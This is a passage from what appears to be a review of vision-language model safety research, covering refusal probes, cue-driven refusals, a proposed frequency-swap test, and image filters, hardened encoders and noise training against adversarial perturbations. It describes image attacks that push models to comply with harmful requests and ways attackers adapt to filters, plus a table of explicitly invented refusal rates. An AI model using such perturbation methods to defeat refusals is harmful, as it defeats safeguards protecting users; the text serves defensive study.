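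The control has 600 groups, built from 578 scenes and 606 requests. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues passed them through two frozen models and trained linear probes on the vector of the final prompt token, which can contain information from both the image and the request. The table shows the share of groups in which a probe on an intermediate layer ranked the unsafe case first.

| What the probe receives | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
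|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Request only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Both, processed separately and then joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Both, processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

The scores in the last two rows cannot come from one input. But the third row shows that most of the signal does not require the model to combine the inputs. A linear probe on two joined vectors computes

$$s = w_I \cdot h_I + w_U \cdot h_U$$

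where h_I and h_U are the vectors for the image and the request, and w_I and w_U are the probe's weights. This is an image score plus a request score. If spoiled food adds one point and a request to serve it adds another, only the unsafe case gets two points. Processing the inputs together improved the result for Qwen3-VL by just 2.8 percentage points. The published rates all fit a test set of 142 groups, in which case the gain amounts to four groups.

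The image score may also reflect something other than danger. The image-size rule that Barrios and Barrios found for MSSBench, combined with a perfect detector of requests to act, would rank the unsafe case first in about 82% of groups, counting ties as half. The probes did better, so size alone probably doesn't explain their success. But the control only rules out decisions based on a single input, so the probes could still rely on low-level statistics. The text descriptions came from only eight templates, so a probe could also partly be recognising their wording.

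### What a probe can read and what a model uses

A probe shows that a model's vectors contain information, but not whether that information affects the answer. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not measure whether the two models refused. By the last layer they tested, the probes' success rate had fallen to 0.831 for Qwen3-VL and 0.556 for SmolVLM2, so the information was harder for the probes to recover just before the models would have answered.

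Other probes from the same study, trained on the public datasets instead of the four-way control, were unreliable on new data. A threshold set to flag 5% of safe records in MSSBench flagged up to 79.5% of safe records in VSCBench. Resetting the threshold fixed the false alarms, but the transferred probes then detected only 6.4% to 14.4% of unsafe records, compared with 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the dataset being tested.

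A model's unsafe answers can show more directly that it recognised what an image meant but did not refuse. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to requests that were harmful only in combination with the image. In 37% of them the model overlooked the danger in the picture, and in the other 63% it responded to the dangerous content without treating it as a risk. For example, when asked how to swap the components of "this mechanical item", it identified the item as a firearm and gave advice.

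To look for the cause, Xiao and colleagues located the layers where adding a refusal direction most increased refusals, and measured the attention weights there. In explicitly harmful requests, the harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text. When the risk was in the image, the tokens representing it received only 2.98% of the attention to the image. They conclude that these layers attend too little to visual risks.

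The two percentages are shares of different totals. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a ten-word request would get 10% of it, while eight risky tokens in an image of 784 would get about 1%. The comparison also pairs text requests that the models refused with image requests that they wrongly answered. Attention to visual risks might be just as low when a model refuses an image request.

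### Changing the model to see what drives refusal

Interventions inside a model give stronger evidence, because they measure whether refusals change. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched ten models for individual neurons that promote refusal. The study used a probe to select candidates, replaced each candidate's activity with its average over safe requests, and kept the neurons whose replacement made refusal significantly less likely. It repeated the search with those neurons switched off, because other neurons can take over their role.

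Using harmful text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model. Switching them off lowered refusals of directly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points. It also lowered refusals by 20 points when a harmful picture came with a neutral request to describe the steps of the activity shown. Refusals of harmful pictures therefore depend partly on neurons found using only text. In some models, however, switching these neurons off mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and changed the decision to refuse much less.

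The same search with harmful pictures found no more than nine neurons in any model. Switching these off lowered the refusal rate by a median of 17 points on new pictures from the same collections, and in Qwen2.5-VL a single neuron accounted for 40 points. On pictures from other sources, the refusal rate changed by less than four points in seven of the eight models that had such neurons. The paper suggests that the neurons respond to surface features of the pictures used to find them. Of the harmful pictures in that set, 82.5% came from a single collection. These results are consistent with a shortcut inside the model, but the paper did not identify the features, which could be recurring subjects rather than texture or colour.

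Refusal directions calculated from text offer another way to look for meaning. D'Incà and colleagues calculated their direction without images, so it cannot contain a colour shortcut learned from a set of safety images. It still separated unsafe pictures from safe ones after they subtracted the component that all pictures share. This suggests that the models represent harm in pictures partly as they represent harm in text. The evidence is not conclusive, because the safe and unsafe pictures may also differ in low-level features that happen to lie along this direction.

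They turned the finding into a method that strengthens refusals without further training. It adds a multiple of

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_c \cdot d\big)\, d$$

to the model's activity, where h_c is the activity after the subtraction and d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method leaves an input alone unless its activity already leans towards refusal. On a test of harmful video requests, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusals by a reported 59.4%. The signal can therefore drive refusal when someone amplifies it. The need to amplify it suggests that it is often too weak to do so on its own.

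### Changing a cue while the hazard stays the same

Researchers can also alter the picture. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) gave models instructions for a household robot, each paired with one safe and one hazardous scene. They then added coloured circles, stickers or patches of noise without changing the hazard. The table gives the share of scenes, from 60 pairs, in which two models refused or warned of a risk.

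| Added to the picture | Qwen3-VL-8B, hazardous | Qwen3-VL-8B, safe | Qwen3-VL-32B, hazardous | Qwen3-VL-32B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% | 20.0% | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Noise patches | 53.3% | 11.7% | 65.0% | 28.3% |
| "SAFE" sticker | 58.3% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 13.3% |
| "DANGER" sticker | 98.3% | 73.3% | 100.0% | 91.7% |

Both stickers add sharp lettering, but they move the responses in opposite directions, so the models are evidently responding to the word or the sticker's design, not simply to extra edges. A refusal can therefore depend on meaning without depending on whether the scene is hazardous. A test that contrasts only meaning and statistics would count the reaction to "DANGER" as a success, even though the scene is still safe.

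Qwen3-VL-8B responded more cautiously to scenes marked with red circles than to those marked with white ones, but most of the difference depends on the wording of the prompt. On 67 pairs of scenes from another part of MSSBench, the model refused or warned in 73.1% of hazardous scenes with red circles and 41.8% of those with white ones. The rates for safe scenes were 38.8% and 14.9%. Hinojosa and colleagues attribute the difference to the association of red with danger, but the prompt in the red condition also told the model to focus on red circles. When the prompt mentioned circles without naming a colour, red circles produced rates of 46.3% for hazardous scenes and 17.9% for safe ones, only slightly above those for white circles.

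In the strongest test, an automated attack put a white circle over the relevant object and red circles over unrelated ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 34.3% to 83.6% in hazardous scenes and from 14.9% to 80.6% in safe ones, and it never named the real hazard. In signal detection terms, the model became much stricter, with its threshold moving by about 1.6, while d′, which measures how well it distinguished hazardous scenes from safe ones, fell from 0.64 to 0.12.

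Closed models also responded to circles when told to focus on them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 26.9% to 61.2% in hazardous scenes and from 20.9% to 49.3% in safe ones. GPT-5's rate rose mostly in hazardous scenes, from 55.2% to 74.6%, compared with 10.4% to 17.9% in safe ones. GPT-5 also named the correct hazard more often, so the circles seem to have helped it find the danger.

### Whether a safety signal can be controlled

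Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argue that evaluations should separately report four properties of an internal safety signal: whether a probe can read it, whether it depends on the image and text together, whether editing it has an effect, and whether the edit leaves harmless inputs unaffected. Their example is harm that arises only when an image and a text are combined.

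Their results for Qwen3.5-9B show why the properties need separate tests. A probe on the model's activity classified 88.2% of examples correctly in groups it had not seen. For implicitly harmful combinations, it gave an average probability of implicit harm of 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it. The probe therefore relied almost entirely on the text.

The signal was edited with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. In LlavaGuard, a VLM trained to classify unsafe content, suppressing between four and eight features removed the signal of implicit harm and left harmless inputs almost unaffected. Suppressing only one feature, or many more than eight, made harmless inputs look harmful. No comparable range was found for Qwen3.5, where weak edits left the signal in place and strong ones also disrupted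 the classification of harmless inputs.

Even in LlavaGuard, controlling the internal signal had little effect on the answers. When Park, Lee and colleagues removed the selected directions as the model generated responses, the share of unsafe responses on 200 harmful combinations fell from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge model, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. This edit was weaker than the one used on the internal signal, and the model could compensate for it in later layers. Still, the result is a reason to measure refusals directly when testing what they depend on.

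### Hybrid images

None of these experiments separates an image's meaning from its spatial frequencies, but hybrid images offer a way to do so. *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) makes them by adding a low-pass version of one picture to a high-pass version of a second. In one example, the people look sad from close up, but their expressions change when the viewer steps back, because the fine detail becomes too small to see and the low-frequency picture remains visible.

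For pictures a and b, the hybrid is

$$h = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \odot \mathcal{F}(a) + (1-M) \odot \mathcal{F}(b)\big)$$

where 𝓕 is the Fourier transform and the mask M is 1 for frequencies below a cut-off and 0 above it. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) tested vision models on 63,000 hybrids of ten kinds of fruit, made with a range of cut-offs, and found that their answers broadly matched what people see.

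In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between people and VLMs. They made 1,680 hybrid images of everyday objects and asked people and models which of 16 names best described each one. People chose the low-frequency object in 79.5% of the answers that named one of the two objects. The figure was 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models which frequencies to use helped only moderately.

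The cut-off was 15% of the maximum frequency along each axis, or about 34 cycles across these 448-pixel images. At that cut-off, neither half of a hybrid reliably determines what a VLM recognizes, so designers of a safety test cannot assume that the low frequencies carry the meaning.

### A proposed test of refusals and frequency

The design below is a proposal. A search found no published experiment that crosses harmful and harmless meaning with image frequency and measures refusals.

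The neuron study provides the closest existing data, because it also tested a plain white image and an image of random noise. Refusal rates for directly harmful requests differed by at most 2.1 percentage points between the two images. All ten models refused everyday requests more often with the noise image than with the white one, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. Strong fine detail can thus have a small effect on its own, although the noise image was also darker on average. Neither image depicted anything, so the comparison doesn't test how detail interacts with meaning.

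The proposed test uses pairs of pictures like those in the four-way control, with a hazardous scene a, a harmless scene b, and the same request for both. Each picture is the sum of a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, a = a_L + a_H and b = b_L + b_H. The experimenter swaps the high-frequency parts to make a_L + b_H and b_L + a_H. The swap adds b_H − a_H to one picture and subtracts it from the other, so both change by the same energy, ‖a_H − b_H‖².

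A low-frequency control of equal energy would show whether fine detail matters more than other changes of the same size. It moves picture a part of the way towards b in the low band:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(b_L - a_L), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert a_H - b_H\rVert}{\lVert a_L - b_L\rVert}$$

If the low-frequency parts differ five times as much as the high-frequency parts, then α = 0.2, and the scene should usually stay recognisable. The control is necessary because dataset cues can occur in either band. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained classifiers to identify which of three image collections a picture came from. The classifiers were right 79.2% of the time with only high frequencies and 70.4% with only low ones.

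All the pictures, including those left intact, need the same size, file format and processing, because encoders retain traces of these. The experimenter should also lower the contrast of every picture before making the hybrids, so that no hybrid's pixel values exceed the permitted range and get clipped, which would create new frequencies.

Next comes a recognition check, in which the model describes each picture in a separate conversation and the experimenter raises the cut-off until the model nearly always names the scene in the low band. The check has to include any lettering that makes a scene hazardous. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), removing the highest frequencies across the grid of image tokens inside language models impaired the reading of text and charts more than other visual tasks.

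The test then pairs each picture with a request to act, which is harmful only in the hazardous scene, and with a harmless request for a description. The model also receives each request with a blank image and with no image. The table shows invented refusal rates for the requests to act, with one row for each explanation.

| What refusals depend on | Hazardous scene, own detail (A) | Hazardous scene, swapped detail (B) | Harmless scene, own detail (C) | Harmless scene, swapped detail (D) | Blank image | No image |
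|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| High-frequency statistics | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Presence of any image | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Meaning, but the swap hides the hazard | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Meaning and high-frequency statistics | 85% | 65% | 15% | 35% | 10% | 10% |

Two averages summarise the four middle conditions:

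$$\text{effect of meaning} = \frac{A+B}{2} - \frac{C+D}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of detail} = \frac{A+D}{2} - \frac{B+C}{2}$$

In the first row, meaning has an effect of 70 percentage points and detail has none. In the second row, the effects are reversed. In the last row, the effects are 50 and 20 points, so both explanations can apply to the same model.

A blur test on harmful images is roughly a comparison of A with B, and that comparison doesn't distinguish the second row from the fourth. Condition D distinguishes them because adding detail from a hazardous picture to a harmless scene raises refusals only if the model relies on high-frequency statistics.

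But D is ambiguous too, because the swapped detail may contain the outline of a knife, and the model may refuse because it recognises the knife. A further condition can address this by randomising the phases of the swapped waves, which keeps the energy at each frequency, and so much of the grain and sharpness, but breaks up the outlines. VLMs rely mostly on phase to recognise objects. When Gavrikov and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another, every model chose the object from the phase picture at least 98.7% of the time. If D remains high with randomised phases, the model is responding to energy in the high band, whereas if D falls, it is more likely responding to outlines.

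The requests for a description should get few refusals in every condition. If hazardous detail raises these refusals too, it is making the model stricter in general rather than changing its judgement of the user's intent.

The test needs a fairly large number of pairs. For one pair, the effect of detail lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error over n independent pairs is at most about 1/√n. With 400 pairs, it is at most 5 percentage points, compared with 13 for the 60 pairs in SAVeS.

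A null result would mean little if the test could not detect a real shortcut. The experimenter could check the test's sensitivity by fine-tuning a copy of the model on safety data in which every harmful image has been sharpened and every harmless one slightly blurred. If this copy has learned to refuse sharp images, the test should find that detail has a large effect on refusals.

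## Filtering images, hardening encoders and changing the safety data

If a crossed test shows that a VLM's refusals depend on fine detail, its developer can filter images before they reach the encoder, retrain the encoder so that small changes to an image move its vectors less, or change the examples used to train the model to refuse. These repairs address different faults. For example, blurring does not change a blank white canvas, so it cannot undo the shift in the refusal threshold that the canvas causes. Researchers have tested most of these repairs on object recognition and description, so their effect on refusals is unclear.

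### Compressing and blurring the image

Filtering requires no training and works even with a model the developer cannot alter. JPEG compression is a convenient filter because most image software already includes it. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, usually more coarsely for fine waves than for broad ones.

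Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested whether JPG compression removes adversarial perturbations. They attacked OverFeat, a convolutional classifier, by moving every colour value in ImageNet photographs up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the gradient. They then compressed the attacked images at a quality setting of 75.

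| Change to each value | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

At 1/255, compression restored 25 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack. At 10/255, it restored 8 of 49. Rounding may explain the difference, because it erases changes that are small compared with the rounding step but not those large enough to reach the next step.

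Dziugaite and her co-authors also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes that compression had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the picture instead. Accuracy fell to 7%, below its level without any defence. The benefit therefore comes from the pattern of the changes, not their size. They suggest that compression moves a picture back towards the small set of images that JPEG files can represent, but they did not measure which frequencies it removed.

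A blur is easier to analyse. The Gaussian filter that later studies use multiplies each wave of spatial frequency D by

$$H(D) = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

A common setting is D₀ = 40. If D counts cycles across an image 224 pixels wide, the filter keeps 61% of the contrast of a wave with 40 cycles, 14% with 80 cycles and 2% with 112, the most the image can hold. Lettering with strokes and gaps two pixels wide repeats every four pixels, or 56 times across the image, so it keeps about 38% of its contrast. That may make it unreadable, and a safety decision can depend on lettering this fine, such as the word "bleach" on a bottle's label.

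Both filters also have a weakness that any fixed filter G shares. An attacker who knows about it can search for a perturbation that works after filtering:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(x+\delta))\big)$$

A blur is linear, so the attacker can calculate the gradient through it exactly. The rounding in JPEG has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation. The search then tends to find patterns that pass through the filter. Attackers who account for a filter this way can often defeat it, though they may need a larger and more visible perturbation, as low-frequency attacks on CLIP did.

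### Correcting only the images that a blur changes

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tries to avoid the cost of blurring every picture. Its defence, CSR for short, uses the finding that a blur moves CLIP's vector much further for adversarial images than for clean ones. For each image x, it works as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy, x_low, with a Gaussian filter of radius 40, and run both versions through CLIP.
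2. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If it is at least 0.85, pass on the original image, unblurred.
3. If it is lower, search for a correction δ of at most 4/255 that maximises the score below, using three gradient steps.
4. Pass on the corrected image with the highest score found during the search.

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

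The first term pulls the image's vector towards the blurred copy's vector, and the second pushes it away from the vector flagged as suspicious. On six general datasets, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the first term alone, 44.7% with the second alone and 69.8% with both. For perturbations of 1/255, the check in step 2 separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC above 0.95 on every dataset tested. The check adds less than a millisecond to the 3.4 milliseconds CLIP takes to process a clean image, while an image that needs correcting takes about 26 milliseconds.

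The table compares CSR with a plain low-pass filter under a strong attack, the gradient search from the AutoAttack test suite, with a limit of 4/255.

| Defence | General images, clean | General images, attacked | Fine-grained classes, clean | Fine-grained classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 78.6% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 8.2% |
| CSR | 78.7% | 66.4% | 74.8% | 60.3% |

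The fine-grained classes are pet breeds, flowers, dishes and car models. The filter lowers accuracy on clean images of these classes by eight percentage points, while CSR lowers it by 1.4 points because it leaves most clean images unchanged.

The paper's headline result against this attack is an average gain of 18.1 percentage points over R-TPT, the best competing method that also leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. The average weights four groups of datasets equally. Measured the same way, the gain over FARE, a retrained encoder described below, is about five points.

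One result suggests that the attacks were weaker than they could have been. With CSR, CLIP correctly classified 43.8% of scene photographs altered by a related gradient attack, but only 39.8% of clean ones. The paper suggests that CSR uses information about the right answer contained in the perturbations. But an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst possible attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. The attacks probably targeted CLIP without CSR, in which case the results do not show how well CSR would work against an attacker who knows about it.

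Such an attacker could try to keep the similarity in step 2 above 0.85, or use a change that survives blurring. The colour attack on CLIP described earlier survives blurring, and CSR raised accuracy under it only from 2.2% to 3.7%.

The check could also fail on clean images. If a photograph's meaning depends on a small label, blurring may change CLIP's vector enough to trigger a correction, which would move the vector towards that of the blurred copy, where the label is illegible. None of the 16 classification datasets tests reading, so the small loss of accuracy on clean images doesn't rule this out.

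CSR also helped complete VLMs. Under an attack of up to 16/255, LLaVA's captions identified the right object in 21.3% of 300 pictures without the defence and 64.3% with it. For Qwen2.5-VL, under a different attack, the figures were 18% and 57%. The researchers did not measure refusals. Neither caption nor classification accuracy can substitute for that measurement, because refusals can weaken while degraded text remains readable.

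### Training the encoder against attacks

Adversarial fine-tuning leaves the image alone and changes the encoder's parameters θ. It aims to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximization is an attack, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the current encoder's loss. The outer minimization trains the encoder to reduce its loss on the attacked image. Each training step therefore takes several gradient steps on the pixels, then one on the parameters. With ten attack steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation per image as usual.

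The loss determines what the encoder has to preserve. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's ability to classify new kinds of image because it breaks the match between images and captions. The method TeCoA puts that match into the loss. With z for the attacked image, φ for the image encoder and ψ(t_k) for the vector of the caption for class k, the loss is

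$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad s_k = \cos\big(\varphi(z), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

It is small when the attacked image still matches the caption of its true class y better than the others.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found two problems with this. The captions cover only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training can distort everything else that CLIP represents. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, whereas a language model that reads the vector does not. Their alternative, FARE, uses no captions or labels. It keeps the vector of the attacked image close to the one that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean image:

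$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\varphi(z) - \varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

A developer can then put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA originally used a weaker two-step attack limited to 1/255, and that the settings from *Robust CLIP* improved TeCoA too. Both methods are still common baselines, for example in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

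The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with three encoders. Training for the hardened encoders used the same perturbation limit as the attacks, 4/255.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked | Reading text, clean | Reading text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
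| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

The caption scores measure overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100. With FARE, LLaVA loses 11% of its caption score and 8% of its accuracy on general questions, but 26% of its accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading. With TeCoA, the TextVQA loss is 44%. Hardening, like blurring, thus harms text reading most. LLaVA also became less reliable about which objects a picture contains. Its F1 score on POPE, which reflects both missed and invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE.

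Schlarmann and his co-authors also ran one of the few experiments in this area that used harmful requests. They optimised images to make LLaVA comply with 40 such requests and counted how many succeeded with each encoder.

| Limit on the perturbation | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

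Under attacks of up to 32/255, the hardened encoders kept the number of harmful answers close to its level without an attack. They did not lower that level, which makes sense because FARE trains an encoder to reproduce the original encoder's vectors, including any that already led the language model to comply. The test used 40 requests, so differences of one or two harmful answers mean little. The researchers call it preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. They included no harmless requests, so the test cannot show whether the new encoders also changed over-refusal.

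### Where the robustness sits

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the layers that make such encoders robust. They replaced the original CLIP's parts with FARE's, one after another from the input onwards. After each swap they measured accuracy on attacked images from Caltech256, a set of object photographs, with the attack limited to 4/255.

The original CLIP got none right. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns each patch of pixels into a vector, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also replacing the first block's attention module raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species not used in FARE's training, replacing the deeper layers lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Nie's team concludes that those layers had adapted too closely to ImageNet.

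To find out what the embedding layer does, the researchers took the Fourier transform of its weights and subtracted the magnitudes for the original CLIP from those for FARE. The hardened layer responds more strongly to low spatial frequencies and less strongly to many high ones, so it acts as a low-pass filter. The paper calls this a "low-frequency spectral bias", which here refers to frequencies in the image, not the order in which a network learns. In a separate experiment consistent with this interpretation, blurring the original CLIP's input, with no new layers, gave 57.5% on the same dataset, almost the same as the hardened embedding layer.

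In FARE, the first attention module's output is nearly the same for every picture. The cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and for 500 random images averaged 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. Much of its attention goes to white or blank parts of the picture. The researchers suggest that bright areas absorb small perturbations. A simpler possibility is that the output hardly changes when an image is perturbed because it hardly depends on the image at all. The picture still reaches later layers through the residual connection.

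Their method, R-Adapt, imitates both changes without retraining CLIP. It applies a Gaussian blur, usually with D₀ = 40, and replaces the first attention module's output h with

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

Here A is a fixed set of vectors that the researchers call an anchor. They obtain it either by feeding a white image to the original CLIP or a hardened encoder, or by optimising it on 2,000 attacked images. The optimised version, R-Adapt+, uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. With an anchor from FARE, β is 0, which removes the module's response to the actual picture. The table shows average accuracy on 16 datasets.

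| Encoder | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

R-Adapt+ beats FARE by 10.8 percentage points on clean images and 4.4 on attacked ones, but its clean accuracy is 2.8 points lower than the original CLIP's. That loss is an average, and some datasets lose more. In a test of the method's components, the complete version lowered clean accuracy from 90.8% to 80.6% on photographs of food and from 54.8% to 46.2% on satellite images.

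The comparison with FARE may be unfair. FARE loses only 3.4 points under these attacks, whereas in *Robust CLIP* its average accuracy fell from 61.1% to 32.4% under attacks with the same limit. The datasets overlap but are not identical, and the encoders may differ in size. Still, the gap would be expected if Nie's team had made the attacked images against the original CLIP and then tested every other encoder on them. *Robust CLIP* found that such images do much less damage to FARE. With FARE's encoder, LLaVA scored 105.3 on captions for images made to fool the original model, but 40.9 when the attack targeted the hardened model itself.

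If the attacks targeted the original CLIP, that could also explain part of the rise from 0% to 55.0% in the layer swaps, because any change to the first layers makes the network less like the one the attack was designed for. The weights still show that the hardened layer filters out fine detail, but it is uncertain how much this protects against an attacker who adapts.

Nie's team also tested R-Adapt+ on captions and questions about 300 photographs. Under an attack of up to 16/255, the best setting raised the share of captions that named the correct object from 21.3% to 85.3% for LLaVA and from 28.7% to 76.7% for Qwen3-VL. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 98%. The team did not measure refusals. The method blurs every image, but none of the tests focused on reading text.

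### Adding noise to the safety data

Filters and hardened encoders are meant to give the language model the same vectors as before. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on safety examples with noisy images.

They first measured what random noise does to models without such training. They used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that can lead a model to continue in toxic language, and paired them with an image unrelated to the text. Two automatic classifiers scored the responses, and a response counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25/255, raised the share of toxic responses in all three main models, by 6.7 percentage points for InternVL2-8B, 2.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 9.3 for MiniGPT-4. Four newer models showed the same tendency. With noise at 70/255, the share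 rose from 45.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision and from 36.8% to 46.1% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety examples. Half come from VLGuard, and the other half are text instructions from earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, 500 of which are paired with a random photograph. The dataset also includes 4,467 examples of ordinary tasks to preserve helpfulness. During training, each picture had a 70% chance of receiving noise, with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15. The researchers trained only the vision encoder, plus the projector in MiniGPT-4. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor.

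The table compares the result with ordinary VLGuard training. Helpfulness is the score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about pictures.

| Model and training | Helpfulness, clean | Helpfulness, noisy | Toxic responses, clean | Toxic responses, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, none | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| InternVL2-8B, VLGuard | 42.9 | 42.6 | 27.7% | 39.9% |
| InternVL2-8B, Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9% | 34.5% |
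| LLaVA-1.5 7B, none | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, VLGuard | 28.8 | 29.8 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, none | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, VLGuard | 17.5 | 17.6 | 41.3% | 43.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0% | 16.5% |

After the models were trained on Robust-VLGuard, noise raised toxic responses by 4.6 points in InternVL2 and 0.5 in MiniGPT-4, and no longer raised them in LLaVA. Helpfulness on clean images fell by 3.7 points in InternVL2 and 2.7 in LLaVA, and stayed level in MiniGPT-4. VLGuard training lowered InternVL2's helpfulness by 17.0 points (the paper prints 7.0, a subtraction error).

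It is unclear how much of this is due to the noise. The two datasets also differ in their safety examples and ordinary tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of noise. The researchers varied the proportion of safety data and the length of training, but did not report a version of Robust-VLGuard without noise. Toxic responses also fell by 14 to 21 points on clean images, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the examples themselves.

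Only the image encoder is trained, and it processes the picture without the request, so it cannot learn which requests are harmful when the picture is unrelated to the text. It can only learn to produce vectors that make the language model more cautious, and the language model's existing behaviour determines which answers change. The lower toxicity could therefore be largely a shift in the refusal threshold, like the one a blank canvas causes in some models. The MM-Vet scores show that the models still answer ordinary questions, but they do not measure responses to harmless requests that sound risky, where such a shift would have its largest effect.

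Toxic wording is also a poor measure of whether a model refuses. A polite, accurate answer to a dangerous question counts as safe, and a refusal scores no better than an irrelevant reply.

Adding noise during training can still remove one kind of shortcut. If harmful and harmless pictures are equally likely to receive it, noise no longer predicts the label, and the model finds it harder to use natural differences in grain. Noise has little effect on average colour. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it shifts the average over a square of 28 by 28 pixels by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be too small to hide the colour differences that separate VLGuard's harmful and harmless images. Removing those differences requires new pairs of pictures, with harmful and harmless scenes from the same sources.

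### Combining noise training with purification

Training on random noise did not protect the models against optimised perturbations. With perturbations limited to 32/255, attacked images raised the retrained InternVL2's rate of toxic responses from 29.9% to 70.6%. CLIP also tolerates random noise far better than optimised perturbations.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a purification step, DiffPure, calling the combination DiffPure-VLM. DiffPure adds a little random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures in small steps. With few steps, some of the perturbation remains, but it resembles random noise, which the retrained model tolerates better. The table gives the share of toxic responses after training on Robust-VLGuard.

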